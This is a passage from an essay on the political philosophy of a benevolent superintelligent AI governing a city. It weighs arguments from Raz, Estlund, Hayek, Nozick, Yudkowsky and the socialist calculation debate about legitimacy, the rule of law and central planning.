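Raz limited his own argument to matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. Outside those matters, an authority isn't legitimate even if it would improve a person's decisions. Placani notes that the yacht club's ban easily meets this condition if a member doesn't care about water toys, but perhaps not if she regards making such decisions as an important exercise of her autonomy. Similarly, a superintelligence might choose a better husband for a resident than she would,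 but that wouldn't make its choosing legitimate. The limit applies however intelligent the AI is, though it becomes harder to defend as people do more harm by choosing badly.

It is less clear that Raz's limit covers taxes. In a democracy, a resident doesn't decide the tax rate for herself either, so the AI has taken away only her share in a joint decision. Kant would say that losing this share is enough for the limit to apply, since he thought that when a people legislates, all decide for all and each decides for himself. Someone who rejects Kant's view can still accept Raz's limit, but will use it to protect choices about marriage, religion and work, which the city's AI already leaves to residents.

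Placani doubts that people could reliably apply Raz's conditions. Raz requires that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. But there may be no common scale for comparing deciding well with deciding for oneself, and people often can't tell whether their decisions have improved. So they may be justified in acting as if an authority were legitimate, but not in believing that it is.

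This problem gets worse as the capability gap, the difference in reasoning power between the AI and the people it rules, grows. People who can't follow a central bank's economists can still judge its record by whether inflation is close to the target. Rost argues that a superintelligence might change its surroundings so much that people could hardly tell how they would have fared without it, and that it could anticipate and influence the measures by which they judged it. The residents know that 9 per cent was best only because the example stipulates it. Real residents would see a wall and dry streets, and would have to trust the AI about what would have happened at 7 per cent.

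### Why knowing best doesn't make anyone the boss

*Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test for political authorities in particular. Raz's moderate critics most often make a related objection, according to the summary of his *The Problem of Authority*, that political rulers need some special bond with the people they rule. Kenneth Himma states his own objection in a title, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*.

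The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better than other people gives someone authority over them. A mechanic may know that his neighbour's car needs a new clutch, but that doesn't entitle him to take the car away and fit one. Unlike most objections to rule by experts, Estlund's doesn't depend on the experts being ignorant or selfish, so it applies equally to a ruler that is always right.

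In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether offenders will commit new crimes. The court allowed judges to let the program inform a sentence but not determine it, and required that they be warned of its limitations. Rost sees Estlund's distinction in this ruling. The ruling is weak evidence for the principle, though, because later research found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers, and a court has good reason to keep such a program advisory whatever it thinks about expertise.

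A car owner can also ignore the mechanic, but a city must either build a flood wall or go without one, so somebody has to be in charge. A resident who voted against the tax could equally ask who put the majority in charge. Estlund answers that a claim to rule must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, which roughly means all reasonable ones. Human experts fail this test because reasonable people could suspect any way of picking them, such as by education, of a bias they can't prove. Majority voting does better because it doesn't rank some citizens' judgement above that of others.

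The AI doesn't rank some citizens above others, and after twenty years of good decisions its competence might be hard to dispute. A reasonable resident could still object that being right about floods doesn't show it is right about religious schools or the care of the dying. On Estlund's view, the AI lacks the authority to tax anyone while such objections remain, however good the tax rate is. But he requires only that reasonable people could accept the AI's authority, not that they be asked. If the AI could answer every reasonable objection, his requirement might no longer rule it out as a lawmaker.

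### Whether residents can see that they are equals

Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on equality. In Rost's account, he holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognize. Citizens disagree about what is good for themselves and others, and tend to see matters from their own position, so each has reason to worry that the law reflects someone else's outlook. An equal vote reassures them because it is equal treatment they can see. The AI may have given the shopkeeper and the nurse exactly equal weight when it set the tax, but for twenty years they had only the AI's assurance that it had. They could tell from the good results that the tax had suited them both, but not how the AI had weighed their interests.

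This argument is a stronger objection to rule by a human elite than to rule by an AI. If only graduates could vote, everyone else would see that the law treated them as inferiors. The AI denies everyone a vote, so citizens can see that it treats them alike in this respect. A follower of Christiano could reply that a primary school also treats its pupils equally by giving none of them a say, and that adults have an interest in having their judgement count. That seems right, but the reply depends less on equality between citizens than on the importance of having a say.

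### Which of Dahl's objections a superintelligence escapes

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl criticized guardianship, or rule by those who know better. Rost reports Dahl's argument that no group could realistically have the knowledge and virtue that guardians need, and that no identifiable group has shown that it does. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, and a benevolent one has good aims by definition, so these objections fail if the AI is as knowledgeable and benevolent as it is supposed to be. But the founders who install it have to tell a benevolent AI from one that only seems benevolent, and their own failings could mislead them even if the AI had none.

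Dahl also argued that governing isn't a science. Officials constantly trade one aim against another, such as safety against cost, and knowing the consequences doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other. This objection holds even if everyone is intelligent and honest. It applies to the tram line but not to the flood tax, where everyone's aims happened to favour the same rate.

Dahl's argument from self-determination applies to both. He thought that people who live under laws of their own choosing have a kind of freedom that guardians can't give them, and that they develop morally by taking responsibility for their choices. John Stuart Mill similarly worried about what despotism does to character. No guardian, however good, could give people self-determination, though a resident whose house would have flooded without the wall may care more about the wall.

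The political theorist Hélène Landemore offers democrats a way to avoid that choice. She argues that groups of people who think differently and deliberate together make better decisions than individual experts. Rost notes that nobody has established whether such groups would also make better decisions than a mind unlike any group of humans. Landemore's argument can't help democrats in the flood case, where the AI had already found the best rate.

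### Reasons that citizens can't follow

The AI could have explained the 9 per cent tax before collecting it. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that those who use it must give reasons accessible to everyone, a standard he called public reason. He thought that much tax legislation did not concern constitutional essentials, so he would probably have questioned the tax less than the charter that lets an AI set taxes at all.

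Rost argues that a superintelligence couldn't meet Rawls's standard. If its reasoning were merely opaque, as COMPAS's was because the developer claimed trade secrecy, disclosure or better tools could solve the problem. But its reasoning might be incomprehensible, so that people couldn't follow it even with full access. A diligent reader can follow even a difficult 200-page judicial opinion because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because it would govern better than people precisely by thinking in ways they can't.

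That conclusion seems too quick, because finding an answer and justifying it are different tasks. The AI might use an incomprehensible model to settle on a rate of 9 per cent and then explain in plain words that the river will probably flood within fifteen years, how much the wall costs and which firms would leave if the rate were higher. Residents could judge whether those were the right things to care about, though they would have to take the forecasts on trust. Rost cites a 2025 article by Mikhail Volkov for the view that opacity matters only if it prevents citizens from judging whether decisions are morally acceptable. Opacity would prevent this if the simple explanation left out what had actually determined the decision, or if the AI's value judgements were themselves beyond human understanding.

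Jürgen Habermas holds that legitimate law has to come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. An AI that made a tax law alone would not meet this standard, even if it explained the tax perfectly. Rost contrasts this with Rawls's standard, which concerns the content of the reasons for a law and not how people arrived at it.

### Consent and acceptance

When they founded the city, the residents might have voted to let the AI make all future laws. Raz considers whether consent could create the bond that his critics find missing. Kant argues that nobody can contract away all their rights and keep only duties, because the contract would remove the right to make contracts and so invalidate itself. The residents would keep many rights, so Kant's argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to them. A simpler problem is that after a few decades most residents would never have voted on the arrangement.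 If they could vote again and reverse the decision, the AI would be a ruler they could remove.

People may also accept a ruler that has no right to rule, or reject one that does. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. "Legitimacy" here has its sociological sense, a widespread belief among the governed that those in power rule rightfully. Social media companies gave far more people a way to publish, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Meta, the owner of Facebook, created an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. In Abiri's view, such bodies can make people more willing to accept how a company moderates content, but can't show why the company should have that power. The comparison with AI isn't exact, because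 people distrust these companies partly for pursuing profit, which a benevolent AI wouldn't do.

Abiri recommends that AI rule-making take place in institutions people already regard as authoritative. In the city, the AI might propose a tax of 9 per cent and let the residents or an elected council vote on it. The AI would then be only an adviser, which even Kant's stricter demand that citizens be co-legislators would allow. If the residents agreed, they would get the same wall at the same price, and the law would be their own. If they refused, some would lose their homes. Anyone who thinks citizens must share in making the law has to accept that risk or say when the AI may overrule them.

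## The case that liberty survives if the AI sets rules and leaves lives alone

The city's AI closed a particular tram line and opened a particular clinic. It could instead have set rules on who may run a tram, what tram companies owe to people they injure and how residents may jointly pay for a clinic, and then left residents and companies to run the trams and clinics. Some writers think people could stay free under such an AI, even if they hadn't chosen it, because it would plan institutions rather than lives. Planning institutions means setting general rules within which people choose their own aims, while planning lives means deciding what particular people are to do, have or become.

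### Hayek's highway code

Hayek drew this distinction during the Second World War, when many people in Britain wanted the government to direct the economy. He wanted governments to plan for competition, for instance by designing good laws of property and contract, and opposed only planning meant to replace competition. *The Road to Serfdom* (Hayek, 1944) compares general rules to a highway code, and central direction to ordering people where to go. If everyone keeps to the left, drivers can get wherever they choose to go, and whoever wrote the code doesn't need to know where that is.

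For Hayek, the rule of law means that a government announces its rules beforehand and keeps to them, so that people can foresee how it will use force and plan around it. This is stricter than acting legally. If the city's charter lets the AI do whatever it thinks best, then closing the tram was legal, but Hayek thinks a law like that only makes arbitrary power legal. He even calls officials arbitrary when they judge each case on its merits without a general rule to guide them. The AI decides everything this way, so it fails his standard even though it decides very well.

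A government could meet the standard and still do a great deal. Hayek thought "laissez faire" a misleading name for his view, and he accepted building regulations and factory laws, even unwise ones, if the state meant them to be permanent and didn't use them to favour or harm particular people. He thought it often mattered more that a rule had no exceptions than what the rule was. But he listed the number of buses to run among the questions that no general principle can answer, because someone has to decide whose interests count for more. (Whether a government that answers many such questions must end up directing people's whole lives is a separate dispute.)

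### A superintelligence that keeps out of the way

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a superintelligence that would enforce very little. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) calls this the Sysop Scenario, after the system operators who look after shared computers. A friendly superintelligence becomes the operating system of the Solar System, and people do as they like with whatever matter they control. If someone tries to turn his share into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt fails and he gets the equivalent of an "illegal operation" message. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but he uses it to argue that an all-powerful system need not meddle.

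He argues that a single enforcer, the Sysop, would prevent two dangers that would arise if each new superintelligence founded its own community with its own laws. Most of these communities might be decent, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and would conquer everyone who lacked perfect defences. Perfect defences would create a worse problem, because someone could found a community in order to torture the people inside it, and nobody outside could get in to stop him.

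To do so, the Sysop would have to know what people were doing. Yudkowsky expects it to keep a presence even on an Earth set aside for people who have refused advanced technology, partly to stop anyone from creating an AI on a home computer to torment it. He hopes this presence would be "utterly unobtrusive". Watching people is not itself interference, so it takes away no personal liberty in the strict sense. But people who know they are being watched may behave differently, as Hamilton's ring-buyer did, and a private browser window wouldn't hide them from the Sysop.

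Bostrom argues more generally that a singleton need not resemble a tyranny, or even a large government department. He thinks only some possible singletons would be rigid, micromanage everyone and keep expanding their powers, though people tend to expect this of any world authority because human bureaucracies often behave that way. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He adds that the inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide the singleton's goals. That would give the inhabitants political liberty as well, but a singleton could leave people alone without letting them decide its goals.

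Even without that condition, the gain in personal liberty could be enormous. Many people are unfree today because other people coerce them. A shopkeeper pays a gang for protection, a wife is afraid of what her husband will do if she leaves, and a journalist goes to prison for describing a general's bank accounts. An AI that enforced only a ban on coercion would free all of them. Human governments have never managed this, partly because the commander of an army strong enough to stop every warlord could become one himself. Bostrom notes that a singleton could also stop a single state, group or individual from using a decisive new technology to harm everyone else.

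A republican would answer that the shopkeeper has exchanged a gang for a master who could do far more to him. That's true by Pettit's test, but the shopkeeper now keeps his money and no longer fears the gang.

### Nozick's communities and the right to leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick worked out in more detail what people might do under such an enforcer. At the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that no single kind of society could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. He therefore describes a framework for many utopias, in which anyone may found a community and try to attract members. A community may be as strict as its members like, so one could be a monastery and another could abolish private property, but it may not force itself on outsiders or stop members from leaving.

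The framework needs someone to protect the communities from each other and to uphold the right to leave. Nozick gave this job to a minimal state, which does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. A benevolent superintelligence looks well suited to the job because it wouldn't take bribes or favor one community over another. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a mixture of societies to guard against stagnation and error, as the existence of rival states does now.

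This case depends heavily on the right to leave, which is easy to overrate. A monk who has given the monastery everything he owned may have no means of starting again. Nozick recognised that children are also a difficulty, since a community might raise them without telling them about the alternatives. An AI could help with both problems by guaranteeing a small sum to everyone who leaves and making sure that every child learns about other places, but each guarantee would add to what the AI decides for everybody.

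Leaving also puts pressure only on the community that people leave. If an abbot is a bully, the monks can go elsewhere, and he has to improve or live alone. But the same AI governs both the monastery and the commune, so a monk who dislikes the AI can't get away from it by moving.

### When the lawgiver knows who will win

The distinction between planning institutions and planning lives has a weakness that hardly matters for human lawmakers. Hayek thought lawmakers could be impartial only because they were ignorant. The person who writes a highway code, for example, doesn't know whom it will help. He took impartiality to mean having no answer to certain questions, the kind we would settle by tossing a coin if we had to. He concluded that in a world where everything was precisely foreseen, a state could hardly do anything and remain impartial. No human state comes close to such foresight, but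 a superintelligence might.

Suppose the AI has to choose between two rules on opening hours. One lets any business open at any hour, and the other makes every business close at eight in the evening. Neither rule mentions anyone by name. Ruth is about to open a restaurant that would do most of its trade after ten. Omar owns a grocery, and would have to pay staff until midnight to keep up with his rivals. Piet lives above the restaurant, and would lose so much sleep that he would give up a well-paid job. The AI can foresee what each of them would earn. (The figures are invented, in thousands of dollars a month.)

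| | Late opening | Early closing |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 3 |
| Omar | 4 | 5 |
| Piet | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 12 |

A human council might guess that late opening is good for restaurants and bad for light sleepers. The AI can predict that it will mean 9,000 for Ruth and 2,000 for Piet, as surely as if it had ordered those amounts itself. Hayek says that when lawgivers can foresee a law's effects on particular people, the law stops being an instrument for the people to use and becomes one that the lawgiver uses on them.

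The AI could toss a coin to choose between the two rules. Ruth would then have an even chance of 9 or 3, which averages 6. Omar would average 4.5 and Piet 3. The toss gives each rule an equal chance but still favors some people over others, because the AI picked the two rules and knows that Ruth will do twice as well as Piet on average.

The AI could instead decide as though it didn't know who was who. Rawls proposed a "veil of ignorance" like this for choosing the basic principles of a society, and the economist John Harsanyi had a similar idea before him. One part of the AI might make the forecasts, remove the names and pass the figures to another part, which would choose. Harsanyi would have the AI assume it had an equal chance of being any of the three. Late opening averages 5 and early closing averages 4, so it would choose late opening. Rawls would have it compare the worst positions,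 which are 2 under late opening and 3 under early closing, so it would choose early closing. The veil prevents the AI from favouring Ruth because she's Ruth, but the AI would still be deciding for everybody how much risk of ending up like Piet is worth running.

Compensation works better, at least in theory. Under late opening, the AI could take 5,000 from Ruth each month and give 2,000 to Omar and 3,000 to Piet. They would then have 4,000, 6,000 and 5,000, so each would be 1,000 better off than under early closing. But the AI would now be deciding how well off each particular person will be, which is what planners do, according to Hayek. He observed that a government has to treat different people differently if it wants the same result for all of them. The AI could disguise the payments as a general tax on late businesses, but if it set the tax by looking at these three people's futures,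 the tax would be general only in its wording.

A more promising remedy is to fix the rules long before they apply. Hayek wanted rules to last so long that no one could tell whom they would help. If the AI chose opening hours for the next century, it presumably couldn't tell who most of the affected people would be, since who gets born depends on so many accidents. Its ignorance would then be real, though Ruth, Omar and Piet would have to live under whatever rules it had made before. But nobody could correct a bad rule. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), raises a similar difficulty about building an AI that would protect liberal democracy whatever anyone told it to do. It warns that the designers couldn't repair a mistake in such an AI, and that locking in liberal democracy would also shut out any better system that people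 might discover.

I think the foresight problem is real but narrower than Hayek's words suggest.

Lawmakers can foresee an effect without aiming at it. Hayek allowed that building regulations have foreseeable short-run effects on particular people, and he accepted such laws as long as those effects weren't the guiding consideration. An AI could likewise know that Piet will suffer and choose late opening for reasons that have nothing to do with him. Ruth still decides whether to open a restaurant at all, which is very different from being ordered to cook. But while a council can tell Piet that it had no idea he would suffer, the AI has to tell him that it knew and went ahead anyway. He keeps his personal liberty, but he has more reason than before to want a say in the rules.

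### Why would a perfect ruler keep to rules?

The 2026 post is mainly about how superintelligence would upset the balance of power that democracy depends on, but one commenter questions whether a good superintelligence should have rules at all. The commenter argues that we want the rule of law mostly because we can't fully trust governments, and a little because we like predictability. Since fixed rules always give the wrong result in some cases, the commenter asks why we shouldn't let a benevolent, superintelligent ruler do what is best every time.

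If a city requires everything to close at eight, a chemist who opens at midnight to sell medicine for a sick child breaks the law. Lawmakers could add an exception for emergencies, but some cases would always fall outside the exceptions. An AI that judged each case would never fine a chemist who didn't deserve it. The commenter thinks the AI could keep the law predictable too, because anyone unsure whether an action would get them into trouble could ask it. The AI's judgment might also replace some rights. Many people tolerate hate speech because they don't trust a government to decide which speech to ban, and the AI could be trusted to decide.

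Asking the AI what it will allow isn't quite as good as having a rule. Suppose Ruth asks whether she may keep her restaurant open late for the next ten years. If the answer binds the AI, it is a rule, at least for her. If it doesn't, she has only a forecast of what the AI will later think best, and even if the forecast is excellent, she has to build her life around the AI's future opinion of it. Rules are also easier to check. Residents can see whether the AI has fined someone for opening at seven, but they can hardly tell whether it has done the best possible thing.

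Yudkowsky's answer in *Free to Optimize* (2009) doesn't depend on distrust. He used to think courts followed precedent out of mere reverence for the past, but then learned that the purpose was to make the law predictable. Judges who follow precedent give up the chance to perfect each outcome so that other people can plan their own outcomes.

He illustrates what people would lose under a more helpful ruler. An AI wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that you will make $999,750 by your own efforts, so it hands you $250 and leaves. That looks like very little help. But if you had been the sort of person who would earn only $400,000, it would have foreseen that and handed you $600,000, and if you had been going to do nothing, it would have handed you the whole million. A different AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, and you end up with $1,999,750. Written as formulas, the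 two policies are:

final wealth with a top-up = the larger of $1,000,000 and what you earn

final wealth with a flat gift = $1,000,000 + what you earn

The flat gift interferes less with your life than the top-up, even though it is four thousand times as large, because you still gain from every dollar you earn. Under the top-up, nothing you earn makes any difference until you pass a million.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that the outcome did depend on you, because if you had taken the $250 and stopped working, you would have had only $250. He replies that the AI gave you exactly $250 only because it had foreseen that you would work. He admits that this is awkward for an AI that wants to help, because the same gift can be harmless or stifling depending on how the AI decided on it. Even the flat million would be steering you if the AI gave it because it wanted you to end up with exactly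 $1,999,750. He accepts this difficulty because people care about steering their own lives and a friendly AI ought to respect that.

His solution is a world with better rules, which must be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. People know that gravity makes no exceptions, so instead of praying to it to spare an aeroplane, they learn how it works and build aeroplanes accordingly. In *31 Laws of Fun*, also from 2009, Yudkowsky adds that the rules should be the same for everyone, and should be chosen well enough at the start that no further pressure on individual lives is needed. He doesn't claim this is the best possible arrangement, only that any alternative should be at least as good.

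This explains why a ruler that could get every case right might still hold back, but it doesn't justify always holding back. Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure. The parents of the sick child feel the same about the medicine. Like Raz's limit on authority, the argument is strong only when doing something oneself is part of the point, as in building up a restaurant.

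The rules also might not be simple. Yudkowsky thinks that modern legal systems already fail his test, because nobody can know all the regulations. A comment below *Free to Optimize* proposes a constitutional limit that one person should be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Another commenter suspects that rules good enough to improve the world would be so complicated that applying them would take intelligence, so people would be living under a mind again. Even a ban on coercion would require judgement. The laser is an easy case, but the Sysop would constantly have to decide cases such as whether it's coercion to threaten to sack an employee, or to buy all the land around a neighbour's house and refuse to let him cross it.

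### An AI-designed rule that people voted for

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes the one well-known attempt to have an AI design a rule and let people choose whether to live under it. Raphael Koster and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, used a neural network trained for a single game, which was nothing like a superintelligence.

Four people played the game over ten rounds. In each round, every player received some coins, and often one player received more than the others. Players could keep their coins or pay them into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent. A redistribution rule then decided how much each player got back. The researchers first recorded how people played and trained simulated players to imitate them. They trained the AI to find the rule that would win the most votes from the simulated players. Finally, new human players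 tried ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, voted for one, and played again for real money under the winner.

The AI's rule won majorities against several standard rivals, including one that shared the fund equally and one that shared it in proportion to contributions. It took into account the fraction of their coins that players contributed, so giving 4 coins out of 4 counted as more generous than giving 5 out of 10. Players who kept most of their coins received little. In a further experiment, the AI's rule was more popular than the decisions of human referees whom the researchers had trained to win votes.

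This shows that a machine can find a general rule that people prefer after living under it for a few minutes. The players had a real but narrow choice, because they couldn't propose or amend a rule and the researchers decided which two they would compare. An AI that aims for majority support may also have little reason to look after a minority, such as the one rich player in a group of four. Koster and colleagues said they weren't arguing for government by AI.

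A later study by Koster and colleagues, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), bears more directly on Yudkowsky's wish for rules that people can understand. Players received money from a shared pool, which could run dry, and chose how much to return. This time the researchers trained the AI to maximise the players' total gains. It learned to give generously when the pool was full, and to give less for a while to players who returned too little. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain. The simple rule worked about as well and the players liked it better, though this was only one small game.

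### Who may change the rules

Most of the other schemes lack the players' vote. Hayek's rule of law specifies what kind of laws a government should make, and an irremovable AI could obey it perfectly. Its rules could be general, permanent and known to everyone, and the residents would have wide personal liberty under them. But they would have no political liberty if only the AI could change the rules. In the opening-hours example, Omar and Piet would outvote Ruth two to one in favour of early closing. If the AI chooses late opening because the total is higher, it may be right, but they have had no part in the choice.

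Some defenders of personal liberty don't think losing the vote matters much. One of them, commenting on their own 2026 post, says that being able to vote is "not very important" compared with property rights and individual liberties. Nozick went further in "The Tale of the Slave", in which a master gradually gives up his power until ten thousand other slaves decide everything together, and at last they count the remaining slave's vote along with theirs. Nozick asks at what point the slave stopped being a slave. If he never did, then a vote adds little to anyone's freedom, and an AI could abolish voting without making people much less free, as long as it left them alone.

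But the tale works because the ten thousand can tell the slave what to do with his whole life. Voters who may only set general rules don't have that power, and the question is whether they or an AI should set those rules. Yudkowsky seems to see some force in this point. In another of his 31 laws, he observes that our ancestors, who lived in bands of about fifty, had some control over their band's politics, and that people in modern nations have hardly any. His stable rules would let people steer their own lives, but they wouldn't restore that control.

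Nozick's framework could restore some political liberty. The AI might enforce only the ban on coercion and the right to leave, and let each community elect a council to decide about trams, taxes and opening hours. Citizens would then have political liberty over most of what a city council does now. The value of that liberty depends on what the framework has already decided. In the Sysop Scenario, Yudkowsky suggests dividing the Solar System equally among the six billion people then alive, and requiring anyone who creates a new person to give that person enough to live on. That division may be fair, but the AI would have settled who owns what before the first council met, and people have fought over that question for as long as there has been politics.

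## The libertarian objection that no planner can hold society's knowledge

One passenger on the closed tram line used it to drop her son at her sister's flat before an early shift. Without the tram she has to give up the job. It didn't occur to her to put this in a petition, so the AI's only record of her was a fare at 5.40 in the morning. A government that wants to run trams well needs thousands of facts like this, and many libertarians think no government could gather them, however clever and kind. If they are right, an AI that directed the economy would often do harm while trying to help, and would do better to leave many decisions to the residents.

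The argument comes from the socialist calculation debate, which began among economists in 1920. The debate was about central planning, in which one authority directs an economy's production and allocation.

### Prices without owners

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate by arguing that a state which owned all the means of production would have no rational way to use them. Suppose the AI owns all forty lorries in the city. It knows how many loaves or bags of cement each one can carry, but it can't work out from that whether a lorry is more useful to the bakers or the builders. If firms owned the lorries, they would bid against each other, and the price would show how much other people wanted one. If nobody can buy or sell a lorry, it has no market price. Masala (2024), in *Algorithms and the Abuse of Reason*, adds that public ownership removes profit and loss, and with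 them a reason to look for better methods.

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. In Lange's scheme, the board picks an arbitrary price and corrects it by trial and error. Suppose an AI planner has forty lorries to hire out. If it charges $100 a day and firms ask for fifty, it raises the price. If they ask for only thirty-five at $130, it lowers the price a little, and it keeps adjusting until they ask for exactly forty. But the board can't simply give orders, because it finds the right price only by watching what firms and shoppers choose to do.

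China's record suggests Mises overstated his case. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, point out that China grew rapidly after Mao's death even though property rights stayed weak and the state kept planning. But firms that had met their state targets could produce for a free market, so the planners could see market prices.

### The price of tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that both sides had mistaken planning for a problem of logic. It would be one if a single mind knew every resource and everyone's wants, but these facts are scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a ship is about to sail half empty, and another knows that a machine stands idle on Fridays. Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. He thought that knowledge of particular times and places was different,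 because it goes out of date quickly and statistics leave it out, as when a count of forty lorries doesn't show that one has bad brakes.

Hayek used tin to show how people manage without a planner. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A firm that makes cans uses less tin or switches to another material. That raises the price of the other material, so the people who use it also economise, and the effect spreads to substitutes for the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them know why tin became scarcer. They need to know only that the material they use costs more. Hayek didn't claim that prices do this perfectly, and he allowed that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached the same result.

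Writers on AI have taken three different arguments from this essay:

- The economy is too big for anyone to compute a plan.
- People can't pass on what they know to a central planner.
- Some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people trade with something at stake.

Lange answered only the argument about size. In a 1967 essay, which Masala quotes, he asked Hayek "so what's the trouble?" and proposed putting the equations on a computer, which would solve them in less than a second. By then he saw the market as a pre-electronic computing device. A column from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, agrees that computers would settle the matter if volume were the only problem, but it interprets Hayek as talking mainly about tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but can't fully put into words.

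### How long would a national plan take to compute?

The Soviet Union had a chance to test Lange's idea in 1962, when the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national network for planning the economy. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, the network would have cost more than a trillion of today's dollars, and the authorities refused to pay.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how much computing an economic plan would take (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012). He starts from linear programming, a method for finding the most valuable mix of outputs that the available labour, materials and machines allow. With the best general methods, the number of steps grows roughly as the number of quantities in the plan to the power 3.5, so a plan with a thousand times as many quantities takes about 30 billion times as long.

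An economic plan has to say where products go as well as how many to make, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. Soviet industry made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and in 2012 a desktop computer could handle 12 million quantities in a few minutes. That would seem to prove Lange right if location didn't matter, but planners who distinguish just a thousand places have 12 billion quantities. Even if the smaller problem took only a second, the larger one would take a thousand years.

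Shalizi looks for shortcuts but finds little that helps. Accepting an approximate plan saves hardly any time. Calculating only the prices, and letting people trade at them, is as hard as calculating the whole plan. Planning parts of the economy independently is much quicker, but each part then behaves very much like a firm in a market. Real industries are also harder to plan than his calculations assume, because many have large fixed costs, and no general method can handle those.

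If "a few minutes" meant three, the plan with a thousand places would have taken a 2012 desktop about 180,000 years. If computing speed had doubled every eighteen months until 2025, the plan would still take more than 400 years. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, report that the computing used to train the largest AI systems has grown much faster, four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If planners had increased their computing fourfold every year from 2012 to 2025, the plan would take about a day.

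A day is a very generous estimate. Much of the growth in AI came from spending more money and building more data centres, and a planning problem may not spread over so many chips as efficiently as AI training does. Shalizi also admits that he chose a thousand places arbitrarily. With a million places and the same fourfold growth, the planners would wait about 85 million years.

So it seems computers could already handle a coarse plan, though a perfect and very detailed one may always be out of reach. But a benevolent AI would only have to do better than people do now, and markets aren't perfect either. Shalizi notes that the same fixed costs undermine the proofs that markets give the best result. The size of the problem is a reason to plan roughly, or to plan only some things, but it becomes a weaker reason every year.

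### A café chain and its managers

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig mainly study whether knowledge can be transferred. They model a firm with a headquarters and local managers, who might each run a café. Either headquarters or the managers must own the ovens. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort in advance, so she tries harder if she expects to share in the gains.

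In the version closest to Hayek, only the manager can hold the local knowledge, and she should therefore own the ovens. Headquarters gains nothing by owning them, because they are useless without that knowledge. Owning them gives the manager a stronger reason to learn, because she can carry on alone if she falls out with headquarters.

AI weakens that conclusion if it can turn local knowledge into something headquarters can store and copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this is already happening. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from checkout data. AI also learns from recordings of experts at work, which lets it pick up skills they can't explain, and it finds patterns that no human had noticed.

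Once the knowledge can be transferred, whether central control is better for a chain of two cafés depends on two quantities. The first, λ, is the gain from coordination. If λ is 3, a manager's extra effort produces three times as much when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the share of her effort's value that she could get without headquarters, so an α of 0.5 means she could get half.

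The model divides the profits by averaging over all the orders in which the three parties might join the business. There are six. In three of them the manager comes before headquarters and has only what she can make by herself. In one she joins headquarters before the other manager does. In the remaining two she joins last, when all the assets are already there, so it makes no difference who owns them. Leaving those two out, her reward for a unit of extra effort is:

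under central ownership: λ/6

under local ownership: 1/6 + α/2

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. It never weakens headquarters' incentive, so central ownership is better overall when λ passes that threshold. If α is 0.5, λ has to exceed 2.5.

In a bigger chain, headquarters may be unable to keep track of every café. Let N be the number of sites and K the number that headquarters can process. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better whenever

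λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are ten cafés, α is 0.5 and λ is 3. If headquarters can process only five of them, the threshold is about 3.22, which is above λ. If AI enables headquarters to process all ten, the threshold drops to about 1.61, well below λ. Six cafés would be enough, since the threshold is then about 2.69.

Central ownership is better whenever λ passes the threshold, but it may also be better when λ falls short. The chain that can process only five cafés might still do better to own them all, for instance if headquarters' efforts matter much more than the managers'.

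The model is also about who should own a firm's assets, and it contains no police, taxes or voters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the same reasoning bears on whole economies, but going from a firm to a state is a large step. A café chain can measure its gains because it buys and sells at market prices. Shalizi similarly says that planning works inside firms because making money gives them a clear and narrow goal. If the chain grew until it owned everything in the city, it would be like Mises's planners, who have forty lorries but no prices for them.

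### Signs of centralization

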